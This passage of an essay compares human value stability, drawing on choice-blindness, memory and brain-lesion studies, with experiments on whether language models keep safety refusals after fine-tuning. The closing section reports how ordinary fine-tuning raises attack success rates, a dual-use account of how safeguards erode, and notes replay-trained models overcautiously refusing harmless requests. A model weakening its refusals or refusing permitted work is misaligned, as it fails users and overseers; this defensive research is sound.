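Some of the remaining shift may be a change in memory rather than opinion. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted altered answers later tried to remember what they had originally written. They misremembered 68 per cent of those answers in the direction of the alteration, but recalled a different answer for only 19 per cent of the untouched ones. Someone who wrongly believes she supported a policy last week may support it this week to be consistent.

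Strandberg and colleagues explain the result by self-perception, the theory that people partly infer their attitudes from what they have said and done. They add that a participant may hold two conflicting records of her opinion, the original and the false one, and settle somewhere between them. In the first experiment, the original answers were on average 23 points from the midpoint and the false ones about 25 points on the other side, roughly 48 points apart. Someone who gave them equal weight would shift by 24 points, which is about the average shift within minutes among accepted answers.

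This explanation doesn't require the original attitude to have become unstable. The experiment also had no group that received the false answer without recalling the issue, or many hours after recalling it, so it can't show whether recall made the attitude unstable. The partial return within a week suggests that much of the original attitude survived, though Strandberg and colleagues also mention other possible reasons, including noise from fading memory and the influence of friends, family and the news participants usually follow. Participants were about 23 on average, an age when political attitudes are least settled, so older adults might have shifted less.

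### Whether the same could happen to values

Altered preferences for faces seem to revert sooner than altered political opinions. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, also altered people's choices between faces. Their preferences shifted at first, but Strandberg and colleagues note that the shift had gone a week later. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the other side's candidates, but the paper claims only a momentary change. False beliefs about the past can last longer. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely told 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and the researchers followed the effects on behaviour for up to four months.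 But avoiding egg salad is easy and conflicts with few of a person's other commitments.

Strandberg and colleagues suggest studying personal values in future work and think they may be susceptible, partly because people had accepted reversed answers on moral principles. They also cite studies in which values changed slowly, after major life events, or not at all. A direct test would alter people's answers on Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, then track their answers and behavior, such as donations or volunteering, for a year or more. A difference of a few points after a week would not show that values had changed, because answers vary by about that much between ordinary surveys.

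Values may also resist this trick because each one has many supports. A person who accepts a false answer saying she opposed a school reform has to revise one opinion. To accept that she cares little about honesty, she would have to disregard her memories of what she has done, the people she admires and what her friends expect of her. Some of these would prompt her to correct the false answer, and the rest could lead her to return to her original view later.

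### Recall as maintenance

Recall can also strengthen a memory. *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation* (Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports that mice that had learned to avoid a place remembered the lesson better after a reminder, as long as the reminder did not set off extinction. *Postretrieval Relearning Strengthens Hippocampal Memories via Destabilization and Reconsolidation* (Tay, Flavell and colleagues) reports that in rodents that had learned to fear a place, repeating the lesson strengthened the memory through reconsolidation only if it came soon after recall. It reports a similar pattern in people who learned pairs of pictures. The process that is supposed to put memories at risk may therefore also reinforce them when the new experience agrees with the old.

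Recall can help a weak memory last. According to *Linking new information to a short-lasting memory trace induces consolidation*, rats that were returned to the place where they had received a mild shock half an hour earlier, and were not shocked again, showed more fear there the next day. Exploring an unfamiliar place during that half hour had a similar effect, so recall was not the only way to make the memory last.

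Recalling a memory can even make new information harder to absorb. Finn and Roediger, in *Interfering effects of retrieval in learning new information*, taught people faces and names, then had them either recall each name or study it again before learning the person's profession. They had expected recall to help people learn the profession, but over seven experiments they found that it interfered. Someone who has just restated her position may likewise be slower to take in a fact that complicates it, though learning professions is very different from arguing about principles.

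Whether recall maintains or erodes a value could depend mostly on what accompanies it. Suppose the official's honesty has a strength between 0 and 1. Each recall in agreeable company closes 5 per cent of the gap to 1, and each recall alongside a persuasive counterexample removes 20 per cent of the current strength. If 2 per cent of her recalls come with a counterexample, the strength settles around 0.92. If 20 per cent do, it settles around 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how frequent recall could protect a value in an honest office and wear it down in a corrupt one.

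It is therefore doubtful that recalling a value makes it easier to change in adults. The strongest evidence for this comes from learned fears in rodents, the best-known human results have not held up well, and the altered surveys changed opinions without showing that recall had made them easier to change. There is better evidence that recall helps maintain what is recalled, although it too comes from simple memories. When values do change, it may be because people keep using them in surroundings that contradict them. A Bennington student from a conservative family probably had to defend her politics often among liberal friends, and four years of that could change her views without any of her memories becoming unstable.

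## Patients whose character changed, or did not, after brain damage

Recalling a value or hearing an argument against it changes a brain only slightly, but strokes, tumours and dementia can destroy whole regions. Some patients then care about different things or treat other people differently, while others keep their character despite severe damage. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of which parts of the brain an adult's values depend on.

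### What a lesion can show

If people lose an ability after a lesion (an area of damaged tissue) in one brain region, and people with similar lesions elsewhere keep it, the region is probably necessary for that ability. This does not mean that the region stores it. A region might hold a value, or it might carry the signals through which a value stored elsewhere affects what a person does.

Researchers cannot choose their patients' injuries, and few people have damage confined to the region of interest, because tumours and burst arteries often damage neighbouring regions too. In a group of six patients, one person who held unusual views before the injury can move the average by up to 17 percentage points.

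Almost nobody fills in a values questionnaire before falling ill, so researchers depend on relatives' memories of what the patient was like. Even a test just before surgery may be too late, because a tumour may already have changed the patient's personality. Abel, Manzel and colleagues, who reviewed the records of 70 people after the removal of a meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining), note that meningiomas under the front of the brain often change personality and behaviour.

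### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above and between the eyes. The best-known patient with damage there is EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful professional and happily married until surgeons removed a meningioma, along with tissue from this region in both hemispheres. Afterwards he divorced twice and entered business ventures that ended in bankruptcy. Eight years after the operation he was no better. He still had superior intelligence scores, so some people suspected him of faking his problems.

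Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in a review of such lesions, describe earlier patients who, like EVR, changed drastically in personality and judgement although standard tests found little or no loss of intellect. Patients injured as adults can usually still state moral rules and social conventions. They can even suggest sensible solutions to a social problem that a researcher describes, but they make poor choices when they have to act.

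Damasio and his colleagues proposed that people normally link a situation to the emotions they felt when it led to punishment or reward. When a healthy person considers a similar choice, the body partly repeats its earlier reaction, which warns them off a bad option. A patient like EVR would know that an option is bad but would not get the warning.

The researchers tested this with a card game. Players draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing how the decks differ. Two decks pay $100 a card but impose losses totalling $1,250 in every ten cards, so ten cards lose $250. The other two pay $50 a card and impose losses of $250, so ten cards gain $250. Healthy players come to prefer the decks that gain money, and they begin to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand. The game concerns a player's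 own money, so it is evidence about foresight more than about moral values.

Part of what these patients lose may be the ability to perceive other people's emotions. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 patients with ventromedial lesions were worse than healthy volunteers at reading emotion from nonverbal expressions, while nine patients with damage higher up on the side of the frontal lobes were not. A patient who cannot see that his wife is upset may hurt her even though he cares about her as much as he did before.

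### Judgements about moral dilemmas

If the damage affected only conduct, patients' moral opinions should stay normal. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested this on six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, caused by tumour surgery in two and a burst artery in four. They compared them with 12 people whose brain damage spared regions important for emotion, and with 12 healthy people. All six patients had normal intelligence scores, but their families and a clinical interviewer reported a moderate or severe loss of empathy.

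Everyone read 50 invented situations and said whether they would take a proposed action. Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" moral choices, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as pushing one person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal situations. On the personal ones, the patients' odds of accepting the harm were about three times those of either comparison group.

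The difference came entirely from 13 hard cases, on which members of the comparison groups disagreed. One was whether to smother one's own baby to save a number of people. On these cases, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If 40 per cent of healthy people accepted such an action, about 76 per cent of patients would. In the eight easy cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient refused.

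Koenigs and colleagues conclude that the patients still knew both that harming people is wrong and that saving more lives is better. Without the emotional reaction that normally opposes direct harm, they decided by the number of lives. This is more than a gap between knowledge and conduct, because the patients seem to have resolved some conflicts between values differently even in hypothetical cases. They could have kept all their values but changed how they ranked them.

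The samples are small, and the same six people judged all 13 hard cases, so agreement across the cases is not independent confirmation. But other laboratories have found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine studies of patients with ventromedial damage, frontal head injuries or frontotemporal dementia.

The emotional explanation is less secure. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers more often than other people, although accepting would have paid them more. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both results, and adds that the money was real while the dilemmas were hypothetical. Koenigs and colleagues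 had already discussed this contrast in 2007, suggesting that the damage both blunts concern for others and weakens control over anger when patients are provoked.

Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage also seem to give less weight to what people intend. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*. A later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, describes such patients as judging mostly by outcomes, a standard by which a failed poisoning is hardly wrong.

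### Damage in infancy

EVR had decades of ordinary social life before his operation. Greene and Haidt (2002) contrast patients like him, who mostly hurt themselves, with two young adults whom Anderson and others had studied. These two had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and the other had a tumour removed at three months. Both seemed to recover well.

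The two patients' behaviour became difficult during childhood. Both later stole, lied often, and threatened or attacked people, and neither showed guilt. Each had a child and neglected it. Their parents were college-educated and spent a lot of time and money on them, and the patients' siblings grew up without such problems.

The two had normal scores on most tests of intelligence and memory, but unlike EVR they did badly on tests of moral knowledge. When given a dilemma about stealing a drug to save a dying wife, they reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. They could think of few ways to resolve a quarrel. They may never have learned the rules that EVR could still recite.

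Two patients are very few, but later work in Iowa supports the pattern. Anderson and Tranel (2009) found substantial social impairment after early prefrontal damage but not after childhood damage elsewhere, though outcomes varied somewhat. According to a 2014 University of Iowa release, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, people with early damage made more self-serving judgements that broke moral rules. One said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss.

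The effect of losing this prefrontal region therefore depends on age. Adults keep their moral knowledge, so at least part of it must lie elsewhere. Children seem not to acquire that knowledge properly, perhaps because learning what is wrong depends on feeling the consequences. Children who lose language areas at a similar age tend to have milder problems as adults, which suggests that other regions take over language more easily than they take over the prefrontal cortex's role in moral learning.

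### Phineas Gage and structured surroundings

Textbooks usually illustrate character change after brain damage with Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through his head. Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, found that almost everything known about the change comes from fewer than 200 words that Gage's doctor published in 1868. The doctor described Gage as fitful, profane and impatient of advice, and reported his friends' remark that he was "no longer Gage". Later writers added most of the rest of the popular version, in which a gentle and reliable man became a violent, drunken drifter.

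Gage later worked at a livery stable for about 18 months and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for years. According to Macmillan, a driver on what seems to have been Gage's route had to prepare the horses before a 4 a.m. start, deal politely with passengers and drive about 100 miles in 13 hours. Such work is hard to reconcile with lifelong recklessness. Macmillan suggests that the job's routine may have helped Gage relearn social skills, but calls this speculation. Nobody examined Gage's brain after he died, so the extent of the damage is also uncertain.

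*Psychosocial Adaptation*, from the University of Akron, describes people with frontal damage as severe as Gage's who adapted well, some without formal treatment. Their days had a good deal of structure, and they learned to use external cues and their own speech to keep track of what they meant to do. These cases make it plausible that a strict timetable can partly make up for a damaged circuit. If it can, some of the steadiness of healthy adults may also come from their routines, and niche picking would then support conduct as well as values.

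### Changed politics and religion in frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes and usually begins in a person's fifties. It bears more directly on values in Schwartz's sense, because some patients change convictions they have held all their adult lives. In *Neuroanatomy of the self* (2001), Miller and colleagues examined 72 consecutive patients with the disease. A social psychologist read their medical records and picked out those whose political, social or religious values had changed dramatically. A release from the American Academy of Neurology, *Researchers Discover Mind's Key to Self-Image*, also lists style of dress among these changes. Brain scans showed where each patient's damage was worst.

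| Region with the most severe damage | Dramatic change | No dramatic change |
|---|---|---|
| Right frontal lobe | 6 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 64 |

The one changed patient in the lower row had the worst damage in the right temporal lobe. Memory and language were relatively normal in the patients who had changed, so general mental decline does not explain the result.

Some of the changes concerned taste. An estate agent who had worn expensive designer clothes and dined in French restaurants took to cheap clothes, gaudy beads and fast food. Another patient's views on sex went from puritanical to tolerant and even experimental, and he urged his children to share his new views. He was arguing for a new rule, unlike EVR, who could state the accepted rules but failed to follow them. He may have acquired a new conviction, or the disease may have removed his restraint on an old inclination.

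The records contain only what families and doctors thought worth writing down, and the study counted only dramatic changes. The result is also based on seven patients with mainly right frontal damage. Dementia also spreads, so the most damaged region on a scan is rarely the only diseased one.

### Whom relatives still recognise

Many philosophers since John Locke have held that memory makes someone the same person over time. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) tested what patients' relatives and friends think. They recruited 248 of them, mostly spouses, through online support groups. The patients had one of three diseases: Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory at first; frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly damages movement and served as a comparison.

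The participants rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits and answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Strohminger and Nichols analysed the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty and loyalty, and the 15 least related to it, such as humour and creativity.

| Average answer | ALS (58) | Alzheimer's (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
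|---|---|---|---|
| "Still the same person underneath" (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity does not explain the differences. In a statistical model of all the patients, participants who reported one standard deviation more moral change reported 0.73 of a standard deviation more change in identity, with other symptoms held equal. The figure for loss of language was 0.15. Memory loss and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

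The result for memory is less clear among the Alzheimer's patients alone, where the estimate for memory loss was 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance, compared with 0.52 for moral change. A study of 114 people could easily miss a modest effect. The same person also rated the moral traits and answered the identity questions in one sitting, years after the illness began, so a wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may remember him as kinder than he was. The study also measured whether patients seemed the same to others, which may not match whether their own priorities had changed.

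### Lesions before a crime

In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues collected 17 published cases in which people with no record of criminal behaviour began to break the law after a brain lesion. The lesions were in several places, including the ventromedial region and the temporal lobes, and no region was damaged in every case. Using scans of healthy people, the researchers looked up which regions are normally active in step with each damaged site. All 17 sites belonged to one network, which includes regions involved in moral judgement and in judging the value of options. They found the same in 23 further cases where it was less certain that the crimes began after the lesion.

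This suggests that lawful conduct depends on connections among several regions. But it doesn't show that a lesion in the network makes someone a criminal, because Darby and colleagues started with people who had offended, and many people with similar damage never do. The more than 25 adults whom the Iowa researchers had followed generally did not steal or attack anyone.

### Amnesia with character preserved

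In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to stop Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing tissue from both temporal lobes, including parts of the hippocampus and amygdala. According to *Learning about the brain from medical history*, a 2019 STEM Learning teaching sheet, Molaison (known as H.M.) woke with severe amnesia but still knew his name and family history and remembered much of his childhood. He formed hardly any new conscious memories in the remaining 55 years of his life. Scoville reported no marked change in his behaviour apart from the memory loss, and the psychologists who tested him over the decades found him polite and good-humoured.

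If hippocampal replay had to keep refreshing old values throughout life, H.M.'s values should have faded after his operation. But nobody had measured them beforehand. He also lived with his parents and later in a care home, where little would have challenged his values, and losing part of his amygdala may have made him more placid.

Another amnesic patient, the Canadian K.C., is a weaker example of preserved character. A motorcycle accident in 1981 damaged several regions of his brain, and afterward he could not recall a single event from his own life, though he kept his general knowledge. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who studied him, reported that his personality had also changed. K.C. could describe his new personality much as his mother did, so he had learned what he was now like without remembering any occasion on which he had behaved that way.

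Damage to the hippocampus may also change moral judgement. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to patients with damage to both hippocampi and nowhere else. These patients refused more often than healthy people to harm one person for the benefit of several, the opposite of what Koenigs and colleagues had found after ventromedial damage. Their skin responses also indicated stronger emotional arousal. They may have refused more often because weighing a sacrifice requires imagining the scene and its consequences in detail, which people with hippocampal damage find hard.

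### Why amnesia is not like frozen weights

H.M. kept his character after he lost the ability to form new conscious memories, but he could still learn. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is difficult at first. He improved over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it before. His case is therefore not evidence that stopping all learning preserves a person's values.

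Amnesic patients can also acquire preferences. In 1985 Marcia Johnson and colleagues showed photographs of two men to patients with amnesia from long-term alcoholism, and told them a flattering life story about one man and an unflattering one about the other. About three weeks later most of the patients preferred the man with the flattering story, though they remembered almost nothing of what they had heard. Such a patient could presumably grow wary of people who treated him badly without knowing why.

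An AI system with frozen weights and no external memory would not get better at tracing stars with practice. With external memory, it would have notes about earlier attempts but still no skill gained from them. This is nearly the reverse of H.M., who gained the skill without remembering the practice. His character lasted while his brain went on learning, so his case does not show what complete freezing would do. It does suggest that adult character can last without a growing store of conscious memories.

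### Stored values and working circuits

If one region stored a person's values, damage there should remove both the knowledge of a value and the conduct it guides. No adult patient described here fits that prediction. EVR still knew his values but no longer acted on them. The two people injured in infancy lacked both the knowledge and the conduct, but they probably never acquired the knowledge, so their cases concern learning more than storage. Greene and Haidt, drawing on brain imaging as well as patients, similarly concluded that many regions contribute to moral judgement and none does only that.

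The shop program can show how a value stays stored but stops affecting behaviour. Suppose a switch multiplies the signal from the program's fault weight of −0.5 by 1 when the switch works and by 0 when it fails. With the switch broken, faulty products score 0.5 instead of 0, and the program recommends them lukewarmly. A developer who inspected the fault weight would find it unchanged, and repairing the switch would restore the program's candour without retraining.

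EVR's case fits a broken switch fairly well. So does the criminal network, since damage at several points along a circuit can interrupt the same signal. Koenigs's patients fit a switch stuck partway, which would change the outcome only when two considerations nearly balance. Frontotemporal dementia is harder to place. The man who preached his new views on sex seems to have had different values, and nobody knows whether the old ones were still there. H.M.'s case shows that the stored part can last for decades without new conscious memories.

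The most likely interpretation is therefore that values depend both on a stored part, spread over much of the cortex, and on circuits that apply it to decisions, including some in the ventromedial and right frontal regions. We cannot tell from lesions how large each part is. Recovery could help, because a patient whose stored values were intact should return to their old conduct quickly once something replaced the broken circuit, while a patient who had lost them would have to learn them again from scratch. Gage became a reliable driver, but nobody recorded how, so we cannot tell which happened in his case.

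## Training experiments on whether language models keep their values

Researchers can test a language model, train a copy of it on something new and repeat the test on the copy. Since the copy started out identical to the original, any systematic difference in the results comes from the new training. They can also repeat the training on another copy to check the result. Neurologists seldom know exactly what a patient was like before an injury, and they cannot give a second patient the same injury.

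Most of these experiments start by post-training a model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on an ordinary task such as solving maths problems. They send it a fixed set of harmful requests and measure the share it complies with, usually using another model as judge. This share is called the attack success rate, and a low rate means the refusals have survived.

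### Refusals lost to harmless training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A customer who fine-tunes a model only to improve its maths may therefore also make it less careful. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues treated this loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, with refusal as the old task and learning the customer's data as the new one, so they tested whether the standard remedies for forgetting also protect refusals.

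They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rest were harmless requests that sounded dangerous, to keep the model from learning to refuse too much. They then trained it on one of three harmless tasks: solving school maths problems, labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or writing Python code.

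Two of the remedies use no stored safety examples during fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for refusals, and learning without forgetting penalises changes in the model's internal responses to the new data. Three others use a small store of safety examples. Gradient projection removes any part of an update that would make the model worse on the stored examples. Refresh learning replays the examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update. Dark experience replay also stores the model's original outputs on them. The last remedy, merging, is applied after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of the changes made by safety training and task training.

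| Method | Maths: attacks succeeding (%) | Maths: problems solved (%) | Sentiment: attacks succeeding (%) | Sentiment: correct labels (%) | Code: attacks succeeding (%) | Code: problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
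| Merging | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

All three methods that used stored safety examples kept attack success below 2 per cent on every task. The weight penalty did worst on maths, where almost half of the attacks still succeeded, and it more than halved the model's score on code. The table gives one result per method, so a different penalty strength might have done better.

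### Why replay protected refusals best

Dark experience replay stores each safety example together with the raw scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token. During fine-tuning the model learns the customer's task while staying close to those scores:

total loss = error on the customer's examples + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

The shop program shows why replay can work better than a weight penalty, which left the program either recommending faulty goods a little or hardly selling at all. If the developer instead stores one faulty product with its old score of 0, weights of 1 and −1 give sound goods a score of 1 and the stored product a score of 0, so both parts of the loss are zero for any λ. Replay protects the program's behavior rather than its individual weights, so the weights can change together. Merging may fail for a similar reason to the weight penalty, since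 it picks each weight separately and can break up a combination that works.

Stored scores also carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they record how strongly the model favoured each word over every alternative. A harder test by Alssum and colleagues suggests that this helps. They made a tenth of the customer's examples harmful, so the new data directly contradicted the refusals. Plain fine-tuning let through 77 to 87 per cent of attacks, depending on the task. Dark experience replay let through 1.7 to 5.9 per cent, and an existing defence that mixes ordinary safety examples into the training data let through 5.8 to 7.2 per cent. The gap between these two defences was small on sentiment and larger on maths and code.

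Lisa, another existing defence, had slightly lower attack success rates than dark experience replay on maths and code but solved fewer of the coding problems. Learning without forgetting appeared to do very well with harmful data, but its attack success rates on all three tasks are identical to those in the harmless test, which may be a copying error. When the harmful share was larger, learning without forgetting lost most of its protection, while replay's attack success rate stayed below 5 per cent.

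Replay worked with few stored examples. Alssum and colleagues normally stored 250 safety examples for 5,000 maths problems, and cutting the store to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. This resembles the simple synapses, which kept a lesson as long as it recurred once in every 50 memories. But the developer had to choose what to store, and Alssum and colleagues chose examples about refusing, so their results do not show whether the model also kept its candour or patience.

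The stored examples may also have made the model overcautious. After fine-tuning with some harmful data, the model with replay refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1 per cent after plain fine-tuning. The results do not include this refusal rate for the safe model before fine-tuning, so replay may have preserved the model's existing caution or added to it.

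Alssum and colleagues tested the other two model families, Mistral and Gemma, only on maths. Replay cut attack success from 83.7 to 7.1 per cent in Mistral and from 78.8 to 4.0 per cent in Gemma, with little or no loss in maths performance. The claim that replay works across three tasks and three families is therefore based on five of the nine possible combinations.

### Which examples erode refusals

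Replay adds earlier examples to the training data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead tried removing training examples that might weaken safety, without storing any safety examples. They measured how much each example would change the model's weights. The change is large when the model's own answer is far from the one it is supposed to learn. They suspected that examples causing large changes tend to undo post-training, since post-training moved the model's answers away from its earlier habits.

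To test this, they took 15,000 harmless instructions with answers and trained three copies of each of two models, each on 3,000 of them. One copy got the examples with the largest corrections, one got a random selection, and one got the examples with corrections closest to the median size. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest corrections | Random | Near the median |
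|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

Bach and colleagues then trained three models on four tasks in a row, filtering each batch of data to keep examples near the median. Averaged over the four stages, attack success fell from 36.7 to 10.2 per cent in Qwen2.5, from 44.2 to 18.3 per cent in Llama and from 16.6 to 6.0 per cent in the smaller Qwen3. Elastic weight consolidation gave 17.4, 40.2 and 14.1 per cent respectively, again protecting refusals unevenly. Limiting the size of every correction without removing any examples barely helped in Qwen2.5, which suggests the content of the examples matters as well as the size of the corrections.

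Many of the most damaging examples had short answers, such as a single label, where the model would normally have written several sentences. But in Alssum and colleagues' experiment, labelling film reviews did the least damage of the three tasks. The two experiments used different models and safety training, so short answers may harm only a model that has learned to give long ones.

Filtering resembles selective exposure, except that the developer does the selecting. It discards the training examples that disagree most with the model's existing behavior, which protects its refusals but limits what it can learn. Using the examples with the smallest corrections protected refusals even better but lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues did not compare filtering with replay of safety examples, so it is unclear which protects refusals better.

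### Whether models revert toward pretraining

Forgetting explains why refusals weaken, but not what takes their place. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models drift back toward the habits they formed in pretraining. Their argument treats a model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. When new data disturb such a program, its fit to each older body of data worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that body:

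loss of fit ∝ 1 ÷ amount of data

If a model has seen 1,000 times as much pretraining text as safety text, a disturbance reduces its fit to the safety text 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the safety data to a soft spring joined to it end to end, where the soft one stretches more.

The derivation assumes the model learned all its data together. Developers train models in stages, and the order of the data can matter more than the amount. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot one set of 17 sums after training on another 17.

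In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three stages, saved each model after every stage and collected each saved version's answers to new prompts. Teaching a later version to answer like an earlier one left a smaller error than the reverse. This held in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three kinds of data, though some differences were tiny. They take this as evidence that models resist moving away from their pretrained behavior. It could also mean that earlier versions give more predictable answers, which are easier for any model to imitate.

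In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data that encouraged positive film reviews or safe answers, then on a smaller amount of data that encouraged the opposite. The models with the most training in the desired direction scored highest at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below those of models that had received less, which a higher starting point alone can't explain. The decline then slowed, which they read as the model settling near its pretraining habits. The initial fall was steeper in larger models (they compared 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in models that had seen more pretraining text.

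Bach and colleagues found further signs of reversion. Models trained on the examples with the largest corrections gave answers statistically closer to the pretrained version's, and further from the safe version's, than models trained on examples with corrections near the median. But the corrections pointed only weakly in the direction that would undo post-training, and only in some parts of the network.

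Another explanation gives pretraining no special role. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how a model's chance of giving a safe answer changes at each step of fine-tuning. Training on new text raises the probability of that text and lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise have written. If the model nearly always refuses in the same words, those words take most of the loss. In the simplest version of their formula, the part of the change that comes from the model's existing habits is proportional to

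− (chance of a safe answer × concentration of safe answers) + (chance of an unsafe answer × concentration of unsafe answers)

The concentration of safe or unsafe answers is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different ways to begin an answer of that kind. Suppose a model answers safely 90 per cent of the time and has ten equally likely ways to begin an unsafe answer, so the concentration of unsafe answers is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If it has only one way to begin a refusal, the concentration of safe answers is 1 and the total is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ways, the concentration of safe answers is 0.1 and the total is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The pull away from safety is about eleven times weaker in the model with varied refusals. The formula applies in both directions, so a model trained very narrowly into bad conduct should also be easy to pull back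 towards safety.

Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that more uniform training data led to stronger reversals. They also found that when a model that had lost its safe behavior was retrained on the safety data, it regained that behavior faster than it had first learned it. French reported similar quick relearning in much simpler networks. The lost refusals must therefore have left some trace in the weights, even though they seemed to be gone when measured by the attack success rate.

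### When values form during post-training

The experiments described so far begin after a model has learned to behave safely. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models acquire opinions. Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that people, or another model, preferred.

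Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights throughout both stages. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When one Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearing its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets were meant mainly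 to teach models to follow instructions, so nobody had deliberately chosen the opinions the models picked up.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets changed these opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal, but they report that support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 under one method, more than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration with Alpaca. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took similar positions and differed mainly in style or length.

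They tested this explanation by creating pairs that took opposite sides. One widely used method then raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the model already leaned that way, but moved it only partway when the model did not. Another method hardly changed support because its loss penalizes departures from the earlier model's answers, and loosening the penalty allowed more change. The models' opinions had therefore seemed settled partly because little in the data challenged them. The same may be true of many adults, whose views on gay rights changed once public pressure became strong.

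The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a similar result in much larger models. It gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the supervised fine-tuning stage. Their results were very close to those of the released models on tests that included moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

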